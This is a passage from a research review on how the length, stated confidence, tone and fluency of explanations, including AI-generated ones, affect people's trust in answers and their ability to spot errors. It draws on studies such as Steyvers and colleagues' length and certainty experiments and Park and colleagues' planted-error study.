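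The online experiment covered all 18 findings. Its 430 participants rated their own expertise on a six-step scale, from no high-school diploma to a research or teaching post in neuroscience or a related field. Adding neuroscience raised ratings among people with less expertise, and this effect shrank significantly as expertise increased. On the researchers' fitted line, it disappears somewhere between a natural-science degree and a doctorate in neuroscience. The online experiment is better evidence that expertise reduces the effect than the 2008 experiments, because it compared experts and laypeople within one experiment, while the 2008 experiments tested each group separately.

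However, the experts were not significantly better than other participants at telling good explanations from circular ones. Across all participants, good explanations had an average rating of 0.89 and circular ones 0.20, and some experts gave circular explanations a 2 or a 3. Experts did much better in a 2019 study by Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, cited by Väth and colleagues, where they rated good explanations at 1.53 and circular ones at −0.66. Still, the online result suggests that a person can be unimpressed by irrelevant neuroscience but fail to notice that an explanation is circular.

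### Highly educated audiences

*Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (Armstrong, 1980) describes how Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly staged the well-known "Dr. Fox" lecture in 1973. They gave a distinguished-looking actor an impressive false biography and had him talk about "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about. His lecture was full of contradictions, meaningless words and irrelevant jokes. The 55 people who heard it, on three occasions, included psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. They found it clear and stimulating, and none realised it was nonsense.

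Despite their education, most of these listeners were probably novices in game theory. They might have been responding to the actor's delivery, his supposed credentials or his jokes, and the study had no sensible lecture to compare with the nonsense.

Knight (1977), in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, gives the experiment's hypothesis that an impressive enough lecture could leave experienced students satisfied that they had learned something even if its content was meaningless. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original video to several groups of students and got similarly favourable ratings. The students had enjoyed the lecture, but when asked directly, they did not believe they had learned anything from it.

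The magazine Discover describes a later experiment with 207 students, in which the lectures differed in how engaging they were and how much they covered. Students' ratings reflected the amount of content only when the delivery was dull. Students who saw the engaging lectures also did better on a 26-question test, so the delivery may have helped them learn as well as raising their ratings.

Armstrong tested experts in their own field. He rewrote the concluding sections of four management journal papers to be easier to read, and in two cases also wrote a harder version, while trying to keep the content the same. He then asked 32 management professors, most of whom had refereed papers for journals, to rate the competence of the research on a seven-point scale. They gave the easy versions average ratings between 2.9 and 3.7 and the originals between 3.6 and 4.6. The harder versions scored slightly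 lower than the originals.

The sample was small, but the writing affected the professors' ratings even though they were judging work in their own field. They saw only the conclusions, without data or methods, so there was little their expertise could help them check. They rated the easier versions lower, contrary to the expectation that fluent text wins approval. Those versions were much simpler than anything in the journals Armstrong examined, and professors may have taken that as a sign of unsophisticated research.

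*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) shows more clearly which kind of knowledge protects people. Eriksson recruited 200 Americans online who said they had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. They read two real abstracts and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food sharing among foragers, the other about how a criminal record affects the job prospects of black and white applicants. Eriksson added a sentence to one abstract, chosen at random. The sentence contained an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times and made no sense in either abstract.

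| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The equation did not raise ratings among people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, but it raised them significantly, in the statistical sense, among those with degrees in the humanities and social sciences and in the "other" group. Eriksson also counts medicine among the fields with no effect, but only 16 people had medical degrees, which is too few to tell. Given how much their ratings varied, the true effect for this group could plausibly be anywhere from about −5 to 11 points.

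### Which knowledge protects a reader

Everyone in Eriksson's experiment claimed a postgraduate degree, so general education was evidently not enough to prevent the equation's effect. Practice in reading research was not enough either, since the effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

Knowing the subject of the abstract may not have protected people either. Both abstracts came from the social sciences, so graduates in the humanities and social sciences probably knew more about their subjects than the engineers and mathematicians did, but the equation impressed the humanities and social science graduates more. People seem to have been protected when they understood the added material well enough to see that it did not belong. Eriksson cautions that he did not test this directly, and the groups may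 have differed in more than their mathematical training.

The neuroscience experiments fit this explanation but cannot confirm it, because experts who could judge the added neuroscience probably also knew a good deal about the psychology it was supposed to explain. Väth and colleagues' scale also mixes both kinds of knowledge with general education, since its lower steps are ordinary school and university qualifications and only the top two concern neuroscience. General scientific training may help in a different way. Väth and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who had taken science courses, or had higher scientific literacy, were better at telling good explanations from circular ones.

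If protection depends on understanding the added material, expertise may protect people less against the influence of length. Someone who knows neuroscience can recognise a pointless reference to the frontal lobe, but padding can consist of ordinary sentences that are true and relevant enough to look harmless. Weisberg and colleagues did not compare experts with laypeople when they tested length, but about half of their online workers reported an advanced degree, and the effect of length did not differ significantly between the online workers and the undergraduates.

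### From satisfying explanations to accepted answers

The neuroscience experiments used real psychological findings. A participant who liked a circular explanation of the curse of knowledge had accepted a poor explanation but had not been misled about whether the effect existed. These experiments therefore cannot measure over-reliance, but they do show that people can find an explanation satisfying even when it gives them no reason to believe anything.

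Satisfaction is also easier to influence than some other judgments. In the meta-analysis of 60 experiments, irrelevant neuroscience affected satisfaction and people's sense of understanding more than it affected how convincing they found something or the verdicts of mock jurors. The students who enjoyed Dr. Fox without thinking they had learned anything made a similar distinction. A gain of a fifth of a point in satisfaction might therefore change very few decisions about whether to accept an answer.

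The explanations were also only a few sentences long, even after padding. An AI answer can run to many paragraphs, and a reader might find that thorough, skim it or give up. Length may also mean something different when a person wrote the text. A colleague who writes a page has spent time on it, which is some evidence that they took the question seriously, whereas an AI can produce a page as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one. Readers who understand this might give less weight to the length of an AI's explanation than to the length of a colleague's, but we cannot tell from these experiments whether they do.

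## Experiments that vary the length of AI explanations

Readers seem to give some weight to the length of an AI's explanation. In an experiment with 179 people in the United States, Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident that the AI was right, but no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Most of the participants (120) saw multiple-choice questions on subjects such as high-school physics and world history, which GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 had answered. The other 59 saw trivia questions that a small version of GPT-4o had answered. Each person saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that the AI's answer to each was right. The models had answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly, partly because the researchers had chosen many questions on which the models were unsure.

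Each answer had nine versions, combining three lengths with three levels of stated certainty. One question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, and the correct answer is their velocity. In the shortest version, the AI said only that it was sure of this answer. In the middle version, it added a one-sentence reason. In the longest, it went through the conservation of momentum and pointed out that the carts' different masses would give them different kinetic energies. Different people saw different versions of the answer to the same question, so explanation length did not depend on how easy the question was.

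| Median length in words | Long | Short | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, GPT-3.5 | 115 | 34 | 9 |
| Multiple choice, PaLM 2 | 64 | 24 | 9 |
| Trivia, GPT-4o | 95 | 24 | 9 |

Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with no reasons. The Bayes factor for long against short explanations was 25, meaning that the data were 25 times more likely if length affected confidence than if it did not. For short explanations against no reasons, the factor was over 100. The evidence is therefore stronger for an effect of giving a reason than for an effect of lengthening it, although a Bayes factor does not measure how large an effect is.

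Discrimination stayed close to chance. The area under the curve, for which 0.5 is chance, averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons. The Bayes factor was 0.23, so the data were about four times more likely if length made no difference to discrimination than if it did.

These two values probably understate how much people can learn from an ordinary explanation. The researchers varied the stated certainty without regard to whether the AI was right, so a wrong answer was as likely as a right one to begin with "I am sure". People took these phrases seriously, which would have made it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones at every length. In the first experiment, 122 other people saw the models' ordinary explanations, and the area under the curve was about 0.59 or 0.60, which is higher but still not much better than guessing.

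### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Stated certainty had a clearer effect than length. People were more confident when the AI was "somewhat sure" than when it was "not sure", and most confident when it was "sure". The Bayes factor for each step was over 100 in each of the three groups, whereas the figures for length come from pooling the groups.

The versions differed in content as well as tone, because the researchers produced the unsure ones by asking the models to explain why they were not sure. In the long unsure version of the carts answer, GPT-3.5 raised the possibility that the carts might move in different directions. In the short one, it ended by saying that a different option was correct, which gave readers good reason to doubt the explanation whatever its tone.

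The models' own confidence predicted whether an answer was right much better than people's judgments did. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so researchers can measure how likely it was to choose A, B, C or D. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and took the probability it assigned to "true". These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an area under the curve of 0.75 to 0.78.

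Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system that lets readers see some of this information through its wording. If *p* is the model's confidence in its answer, the rule is:

- "not sure" if p ≤ θ₁
- "somewhat sure" if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂
- "sure" if p > θ₂

For GPT-3.5, the thresholds θ₁ and θ₂ were 0.65 and 0.75. The rule did not depend on length. The researchers reused ratings from the second experiment instead of recruiting new participants, and kept only those where the person happened to have seen the wording the rule would have chosen.

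| Human judgments | Calibration error, ordinary wording | Calibration error, matched wording | Area under the curve, ordinary wording | Area under the curve, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Calibration and discrimination improved for all three models. The table somewhat overstates the rule's benefit, because the researchers picked the thresholds that worked best on these same ratings. But the benefit does not depend on using the best thresholds. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, the area under the curve was still 0.649 and the calibration error 0.203. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure, which kept more of the content the same. The results were similar.

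In the multiple-choice groups, participants gave their own answer after rating the AI's, and those answers were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of little use to people who have no better answer and cannot look one up. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answer to those questions was right 39% of the time.

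The researchers report that most participants lacked specialist knowledge of the topics, so the experiment is mainly about novices. A physicist who learned that the AI was unsure about the question on the carts could have worked out the answer.

The models were also old, as GPT-3.5 had been out for more than two years when UC Irvine (2025) announced the results. Current models would get most of these questions right, so someone who believed all their answers would make fewer mistakes than the participants did. Current models can also write far more than 115 words, and the experiment cannot show whether confidence keeps rising beyond that length.

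### Is there a ceiling?

Two other experiments suggest that the effect of longer explanations levels off early. In *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance* (Maehigashi and Yamada, 2025), people chose a route with the help of an AI's recommendation. They trusted and accepted the recommendation more when it came with an explanation in Japanese than when it came with none, but 300 characters increased trust and acceptance no more than 100 did. In the second experiment, people accepted the recommendation more with explanations of 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50, but acceptance did not differ among 100, 300 and 1,000. Trust ratings did not depend on length.

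Maehigashi and Yamada say the effect of length levels off at about 100 characters, or roughly 50 words of English. However, they report that 300 characters had a greater effect than 50 but do not report that 100 did, so the effect might level off anywhere between 50 and 300. The choice of route was also a matter of preference, so the experiment cannot show whether longer explanations made people accept bad advice.

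The results of Steyvers and colleagues would fit a ceiling of around 50 words, beyond which longer explanations no longer raise confidence. Their short explanations had median lengths of 24 to 34 words and their long ones 64 to 115, so the increase in confidence between the two could have come entirely from the first 50 words.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, found a similar pattern among 752 people acting as hiring managers. Participants saw ten past hiring decisions, then predicted whether each new candidate would be hired, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. A formula determined the right answer from ratings of the candidate's education, experience and personality fit, giving personality fit the most weight. The AI never received the personality rating. Participants saw it only after the first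 20 candidates, for the next 20, and the researchers told them that the AI lacked it.

One group saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking". Another group saw an extensive account of the AI's reasoning, which reached the recommendation by three separate paths. A third group saw a brief version containing only the first path.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, personality rating hidden | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
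| Agreement with the AI, personality rating shown | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the personality rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

When people could see the personality rating, showing brief reasoning raised their agreement with the AI by 4.0 points, and the two extra paths added only another 0.4. The experiment detected the first increase easily, so it would probably have detected a second one of similar size. When the rating was hidden, the differences were smaller, perhaps because people already agreed with the AI almost 90% of the time.

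The reasoning also seems to have made people use their own information less. Seeing the personality rating gave people a good reason to overrule the AI, but those who had seen its reasoning did so less often. Their accuracy also improved less when the rating appeared, which is consistent with this but harder to interpret, because they had less room to improve. With the rating hidden, following the AI was usually sensible, and people who saw its reasoning were already slightly more accurate.

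### From no reasons to some reasons

These experiments suggest that the largest effect comes from giving some reasons rather than none. In other work, Kim and colleagues found that a paragraph of explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who checked an AI's answers against a source document relied on the answers more, and missed errors, when they also had an explanation from a language model. They also trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, though they trusted the explanation itself no more than the other supporting material.

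Adding reasons to a bare answer changes its content as well as its length. Even one sentence of reasoning gives readers something to assess, because it tells them something about why the answer might be right. It can be sensible to accept an answer more readily after reading a reason, but less so if the reason is equally persuasive when the answer is wrong.

The experiments also measured different things. Steyvers and colleagues asked for a probability, which can rise a little with every sentence. Chen and colleagues recorded whether people agreed with the AI, and Maehigashi and Yamada recorded whether they accepted its recommendation. Someone who goes from 70% to 75% confident after reading a longer explanation would probably accept the answer either way. Length could therefore keep raising confidence after it has stopped changing decisions. That would still matter if the extra confidence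 made people less likely to check the answer.

More explanation can reduce agreement. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, asked 34 people with programming experience whether to accept proposed changes to real software. Participants agreed with the AI's recommendation 66.7% of the time when it came alone and 89.2% with review comments. When the AI also highlighted the relevant code and added explanations beside it, agreement fell to 77.5%, even though participants gave this version the highest trust ratings. Gao and colleagues suggest that fuller explanations lead developers to question the AI more. The added explanations pointed to particular lines of code, so they may have been easier to check than general comments.

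### Does a medium length work best?

A longer explanation of a wrong answer might also help people notice the mistake, up to a point. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 professionals from fields such as finance and healthcare, who judged whether an AI had answered 15 critical-thinking questions correctly. One question asked whether a statement about free speech depended on a particular assumption. The AI's outputs were between 42 and 150 words long, and the researchers sorted them into short, medium and long afterwards.

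The table gives their statistical model's estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last row calculates discrimination from the other two.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs judged right | 72% (53–85) | 81% (72–88) | 80% (54–93) |
| Wrong outputs judged wrong | 25% (13–42) | 54% (36–71) | 31% (17–49) |
| Discrimination (d′) | −0.12 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

People seem to have been much better at catching errors in medium-length outputs than in short or long ones. With short outputs, they accepted wrong ones slightly more often than right ones. Acceptance of wrong outputs fell from short to medium outputs, then rose for long ones. If this pattern is real, it does not fit the idea that people simply accept longer answers more readily.

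The pattern is doubtful because the intervals for wrong outputs overlap and the whole experiment included only seven wrong outputs, or two or three per length group on average. Each question also appeared at only one length. If the medium group happened to include a question with an obvious error, people would have done well on that question at any length. Friedman and colleagues adjusted for differences in difficulty between questions, but no statistical adjustment can reliably separate difficulty from length with so few questions.

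The errors were also unusual because the researchers left the reasoning intact and changed only the conclusion, so every wrong output contradicted itself. One participant wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". A reader could catch such an error by comparing the last line with the reasoning before it. Real mistakes often start early in the reasoning and lead consistently to the wrong conclusion, so this comparison would not reveal them.

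### More words or more claims

Longer explanations usually make more claims, so in nearly all of these experiments, people who respond to the longer text might be responding to its length or to the added content. Steyvers and colleagues produced their short explanations by telling the models to use as few words as possible, and the models left out reasons as a result. In the hiring experiment, the extensive reasoning contained two more arguments than the brief version.

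A longer explanation of a wrong answer gives readers more chances to notice the error, but it might also impress those who miss it. Suppose that each sentence has an independent 10% chance of revealing the error to a careful reader. The chance that at least one sentence reveals it is 1 − 0.9² = 19% for a two-sentence explanation and 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% for a ten-sentence one. An experiment that compared only these two explanations would measure the combined result, and could find no effect of length even if both effects were large.

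Some researchers deliberately vary content along with length. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people gave their views on factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI's response. The less detailed responses contained one fact and one source, with at most one statistic. The more detailed ones had at least two of each. More detail moved people's beliefs an estimated 3.7 points further towards the AI's position on a 100-point scale, and made them more likely to change sides. The AI was always right on the factual claims, so following the more detailed responses was a good idea there. Because the extra evidence also made the responses longer, the experiment doesn't show how much people would respond to the extra words alone.

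Records of AI tutoring suggest that length and content may have different effects. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) reports that students who had expressed confusion showed less understanding after longer replies and were more likely to become confused again. Replies that explained the point in concrete terms were associated with better understanding, even after controlling for length. But the study did not assign replies at random, and the tutor may have written more when a student was badly stuck.

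In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers compare AI-written legal documents of different quality. The better document was almost always longer, so the researchers had the AI rewrite the weaker one to reverse the length gap while keeping it about the same size. In 300 repeated comparisons, the lawyers' preference for the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

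If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, the better document would win 57% of the time at equal length, halfway between the two figures. Length would then account for 13.3 points of its original 20.3-point lead over chance, or about two thirds. However, the AI could have used the extra space for useful legal analysis, in which case the lawyers were right to prefer the new version. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the lawyers were responding to the length itself or to better analysis.

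### Padding as a control

A *padding control* is a longer version of a text that adds no information. If readers rate it more highly than the original, added information cannot be the reason.

*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of padding on ratings of human-written reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The researchers lengthened ten reviews by hand from an average of 268 words to 755 by repeating the summary in other sections, turning headings into introductory sentences and copying in the submitted paper's abstract. The 458 raters were reviewers or senior reviewers with relevant expertise, and they could consult the submitted paper. Each saw either the original or the padded version of one review.

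The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. Raters also scored their coverage of the required aspects 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale, even though they covered nothing more. Length evidently influenced these raters despite their expertise. But they were rating review quality, which has no correct answer to check, so the result might not carry over to experts who can work out whether an AI's answer is right.

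Computer scientists who study how AI systems judge text have developed more informative versions of this control. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares an answer with a padded version of itself in one test, and a complete answer with a truncated one in another. A judge who goes by length alone will prefer the longer text in both tests, while a judge who goes by content will do so only in the second. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) uses three kinds of added text: irrelevant material, repetition of earlier points, and new, relevant material.

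An experiment with people could make the same kinds of additions to right and wrong AI answers. Suppose the question is whether the lungs or the skin have a higher percentage of water. Each answer could come with a one-line explanation, either alone or followed by a restatement, true but irrelevant facts about the organ, or the actual percentages. If the restatement made people accept both answers more often, they would be responding to length. If the percentages made them accept the correct answer, "the lungs", more often and "the skin" less often, they would be using the content.

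The irrelevant facts would be the most interesting addition to test on both novices and domain experts. A novice may not realise that the skin's size doesn't affect what percentage of it is water, and could reasonably mistake the size for evidence. An expert should know that it is irrelevant, so if adding it still made the expert more confident, the most likely reason would be the length of the text.

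## Experiments that vary the confidence and fluency of AI explanations

An experimenter can change an explanation's tone by replacing a few words, so tone is easier than length to separate from content. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) changed the tone of AI reasoning about moral questions in this way. Each of 800 people in the United States saw one example: an image, a short description of a social situation, step-by-step reasoning about it and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable.

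The researchers checked AI-written explanations for errors, then left some intact and planted one error in each of the others. The error was an omission, which removed a step that the verdict depended on; a contradiction, which reversed a claim so that it clashed with the rest of the reasoning; or an invention, which added a plausible detail that was in neither the image nor the description. They also varied the tone, using hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral ("likely", "suggests") or confident ("definitely", "without doubt") wording. Explanations were nearly the same length in all three tones.

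Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Discrimination (d′) | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
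| Invention | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The d′ values are calculated from the percentages, with reports of errors in intact reasoning counted as false alarms. Omissions were by far the hardest errors to spot, presumably because nothing on the page is wrong and the reader has to notice that something is missing. Some readers may also have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. Six AI models that looked for the same errors also had the most trouble with omissions, which were the most common error in the models' own reasoning.

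| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People reported fewer errors when the reasoning sounded confident. The coefficient for confident wording compared with neutral was −0.49, which multiplies the odds of reporting an error by about 0.61. Someone with an even chance of reporting an error in neutral reasoning would have a 38% chance if the same reasoning sounded confident. Tone had no significant effect on agreement or trust.

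Park and colleagues describe this as a fall in error detection, but people may have just become less willing to report errors. The reporting rates average about 46% across tones but 58% across the three kinds of flawed reasoning, so the rates by tone seem to include intact reasoning, where reporting an error is a false alarm. If confident wording reduced reports for intact and flawed reasoning alike, it affected people's willingness to report errors more than their ability to tell the two apart. However, the fall was largest for omissions, which suggests that people did miss some errors they would otherwise have caught.

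Trust ratings showed no change, but the fall in error reports would have changed them too little for the experiment to detect. Among people who saw flawed reasoning, those who reported an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99, and those who missed it gave 3.12. Even if noticing the error caused this whole difference, a 6.5-percentage-point fall in error reports would raise average trust by only about 0.07 points, and the margin of error on the trust ratings was nearly 0.2 points.

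People's opinion of the verdict mattered far more than tone. Half of the verdicts contradicted the label in the collection the scenarios came from. When the reasoning had no planted error, average agreement fell from 5.86 for verdicts that matched the label to 2.54 for those that did not, while reports of errors rose from 4% to 27%. People seem to have treated a verdict they disliked as evidence of bad reasoning. That is partly fair, since reasoning that leads to a bad verdict has presumably gone wrong somewhere, even if it contains none of the three planted errors.

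### Certainty in a separate statement

In *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 68 participants each judged six AI answers to factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Each answer included correct or flawed reasoning, followed by one sentence expressing confidence ("I am confident in my reasoning"), one expressing doubt, or neither.

| | Confident statement | No statement | Doubtful statement |
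|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the answer | 96% | 91% | 84% |
| Confidence in own decision (1–7) | 5.96 | 5.59 | 5.31 |
| Trust in the information (1–5) | 4.14 | 3.97 | 3.75 |

Each column covers 136 decisions, so compared with no statement, the confident statement led to about seven more acceptances and the doubtful one led to about ten fewer. Flawed reasoning reduced acceptance from 94% to 86%.

Accepting these answers is not necessarily over-reliance. In the Miami example, the reasoning wrongly places the city in California, but the final answer, that Miami is not on the West Coast, is correct. Participants should therefore accept it, and rejecting it because of the flawed reasoning would be under-reliance. If the other questions followed the same pattern, the experiment cannot show whether a confident statement makes people accept wrong answers.

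Sun and colleagues also varied when the reasoning appeared. Some people saw it immediately, some after a short delay, and others only if they pressed a button. The timing made no significant difference, but with only about 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

Statements of certainty matter much more when people have no other information to judge an AI by. In *Rel-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people play a trivia game in which they saw a question and the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", but never its answer. Players could rely on the AI, gaining points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or say they would look up the answer later, which scored nothing. In an experiment with 50 people, players relied on the AI 95.2% of the time when it sounded certain and 9.6% when it sounded unsure.

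The game measures how much weight people give these phrases when they have no other evidence, so it cannot show how much the phrases would matter to someone who could see the answer and had some idea whether it was right.

How much people rely on a phrase also depends on what else the AI has said. Players relied on moderately confident phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure it's", 57.4% of the time when the AI otherwise sounded unsure and 52.4% of the time when it otherwise sounded certain. In another experiment, when the AI sounded unsure, players relied on it 14.6% of the time for college mathematics but 7.3% of the time for law. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because people still think of computers as good at calculation.

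Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), cited by Zhou and colleagues, found in a medical experiment that people relied less on an AI that hedged in the first person, as in "I'm not sure", than on one that hedged impersonally.

An answer without any statement of certainty may still sound confident. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) report in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* that people tend to rely even more on plain statements, such as "The answer is", than on emphatic ones. Sun and colleagues found the reverse, but they added their confident statement after an answer and reasoning that people could already read.

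Rathi and colleagues ran a similar game with people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each language pair. Players relied on emphatic phrases 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English. Hedges are more common in Japanese, so readers may take them as politeness rather than doubt.

To estimate the risk of over-reliance, Rathi and colleagues multiply the rate at which people relied on emphatic phrases by the share of a model's emphatic answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model, this gives 66.3% × 11.3% = 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The calculation assumes that people rely on right and wrong emphatic answers equally often. That may be roughly true of novices, but a domain expert who could see the answers would reject some of the wrong ones.

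### Putting doubt in the right places

Expressing doubt helps people judge answers if the AI does it mainly when it is wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a person and an AI worked together over a series of turns. When the researchers added hedges to exactly the turns where the AI was wrong, acceptance of its errors fell from 59% to 34%. People's ratings of how confident the AI seemed fell by 50 points, but their estimates of how likely it was to be right fell by only 17. They evidently noticed the hedges but did not fully believe them.

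The results were less encouraging when the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went. Of its 42 hedged turns, 29 were wrong and 13 were right. Acceptance fell by 15.8 points on the errors it hedged and by 18.4 points on correct turns. Neither change was statistically significant, but if both are real, the hedges made people more cautious without helping them tell right from wrong.

General warnings are similarly limited because they apply equally to every answer. They can make people more careful, but they don't help them decide which answers to doubt. In an experiment on health information reported in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), average trust in the AI was 2.73 on a five-point scale among the 384 people who received some form of explicit risk communication and 3.13 among the 116 who did not.

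People may trust an AI more when it expresses moderate uncertainty, as they did in an experiment by Xu, Song and Lee (2025) cited by Rathi and colleagues. Palmeira and Heath found something similar with human advisers.

### Why tone does not always change people's confidence

Confident wording barely changed agreement or trust in Park and colleagues' experiment, but stated certainty clearly raised people's confidence in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason for the difference is where the certainty appears. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty about a whole answer from uncertainty about a reasoning step or a single word. "I am sure" is an estimate of how likely the whole answer is to be right. "Clearly" in the middle of an argument gives no such estimate, but it may discourage the reader from questioning that step. Readers would then report fewer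 errors without thinking any better of the conclusion.

The type of question probably matters too. Someone who does not know the capital of Kiribati has little reason to doubt an AI that sounds certain. But most people have their own view of whether a person in a picture is behaving badly, and a word like "definitely" is weak evidence by comparison. Agreement differed greatly between the two kinds of verdict, which suggests that people relied heavily on their own moral judgment. This would have reduced any effect of tone on agreement.

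*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that human persuaders used hedging words about 40% more often than AI models did. The paper suggests that the models' emphatic style may backfire when they argue for an answer the reader knows is wrong.

The experiments also differed in how easily people could compare tones. Participants in the experiments by Steyvers, Sun and Zhou and their colleagues saw several levels of certainty, so a doubtful statement would have stood out next to confident ones. Park and colleagues showed each person only one tone, and people used to confident AI text may have found a confident tone unremarkable.

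Finally, Steyvers and colleagues asked people how confident they were that a particular answer was correct, which neither of Park and colleagues' ratings measures. People could have become slightly more confident in the reasoning without changing either rating.

To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would have to express the same degree of certainty either in a final statement or throughout the reasoning, on both factual and moral questions. *Believing the Machine* (Shipton, Hartley and colleagues, 2026) proposes three experiments that vary confidence, explanation depth, and confidence together with accuracy. They would record biometric responses as well as trust, but there are no results yet.

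### Fluent text, true or false

Researchers have isolated the effect of fluency less well than the effects of length and tone. AI models write fluently almost all the time, so experiments that use their ordinary answers have little variation in fluency to study. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), readers compared pairs of texts and found the AI-written one easier to read about 70% of the time.

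*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating chatbot answers noticed fewer errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent. Fluency may have made readers less careful, but the more plausible answers may also have contained subtler errors, which would be harder to find even in clumsy prose.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Beyond "Made with AI"* that readers fall into a "fluency trap", in which they trust polished text because good writing used to require skill and effort. The researchers asked 81 people without expert knowledge of the topics to rate short academic summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were accurate, while others contained inventions such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China. The researchers matched the two kinds in length, tone and scholarly style.

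When people saw only the text, they rated the fabricated summaries 6.28 on average and the accurate ones 5.78, a difference that was not statistically significant. One participant said the texts "sound believable and well written". These novices could not tell the accurate summaries from the fabricated ones, but the experiment does not show that fluency was the reason, because every summary was fluent. People who know nothing about early Chinese dynasties might have accepted the Hua Dynasty just as readily in awkward prose. The topics also differed, since the accurate summary in this condition was always about quantum computing and the fabricated ones were about silk or matcha.

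Zhang and colleagues also tested a panel beside the text that showed how many of the text's claims had supporting evidence. With the panel, fabricated summaries scored 3.93 and accurate ones 8.08. The researchers made the panel always correct, so the result shows that people will use good evidence even when the text beside it is fluent.

In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), 606 people read excerpts written by humans or by an AI model. They found the AI's text clearer and more engaging than the human-written text, but no more competent or trustworthy.

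### The same claims in easier words

To isolate fluency, researchers would need to change how easily an AI answer reads while keeping its claims the same, and then measure how often people accept right and wrong versions. Very few experiments seem to have done this. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) kept the text identical and varied how fast the AI's writing appeared on the screen. People found 600 words a minute the most comfortable reading speed and rated the text's quality highest at that speed. However, they were imagining themselves as writers working with an AI tool, and people can rate a text's quality highly without believing it.

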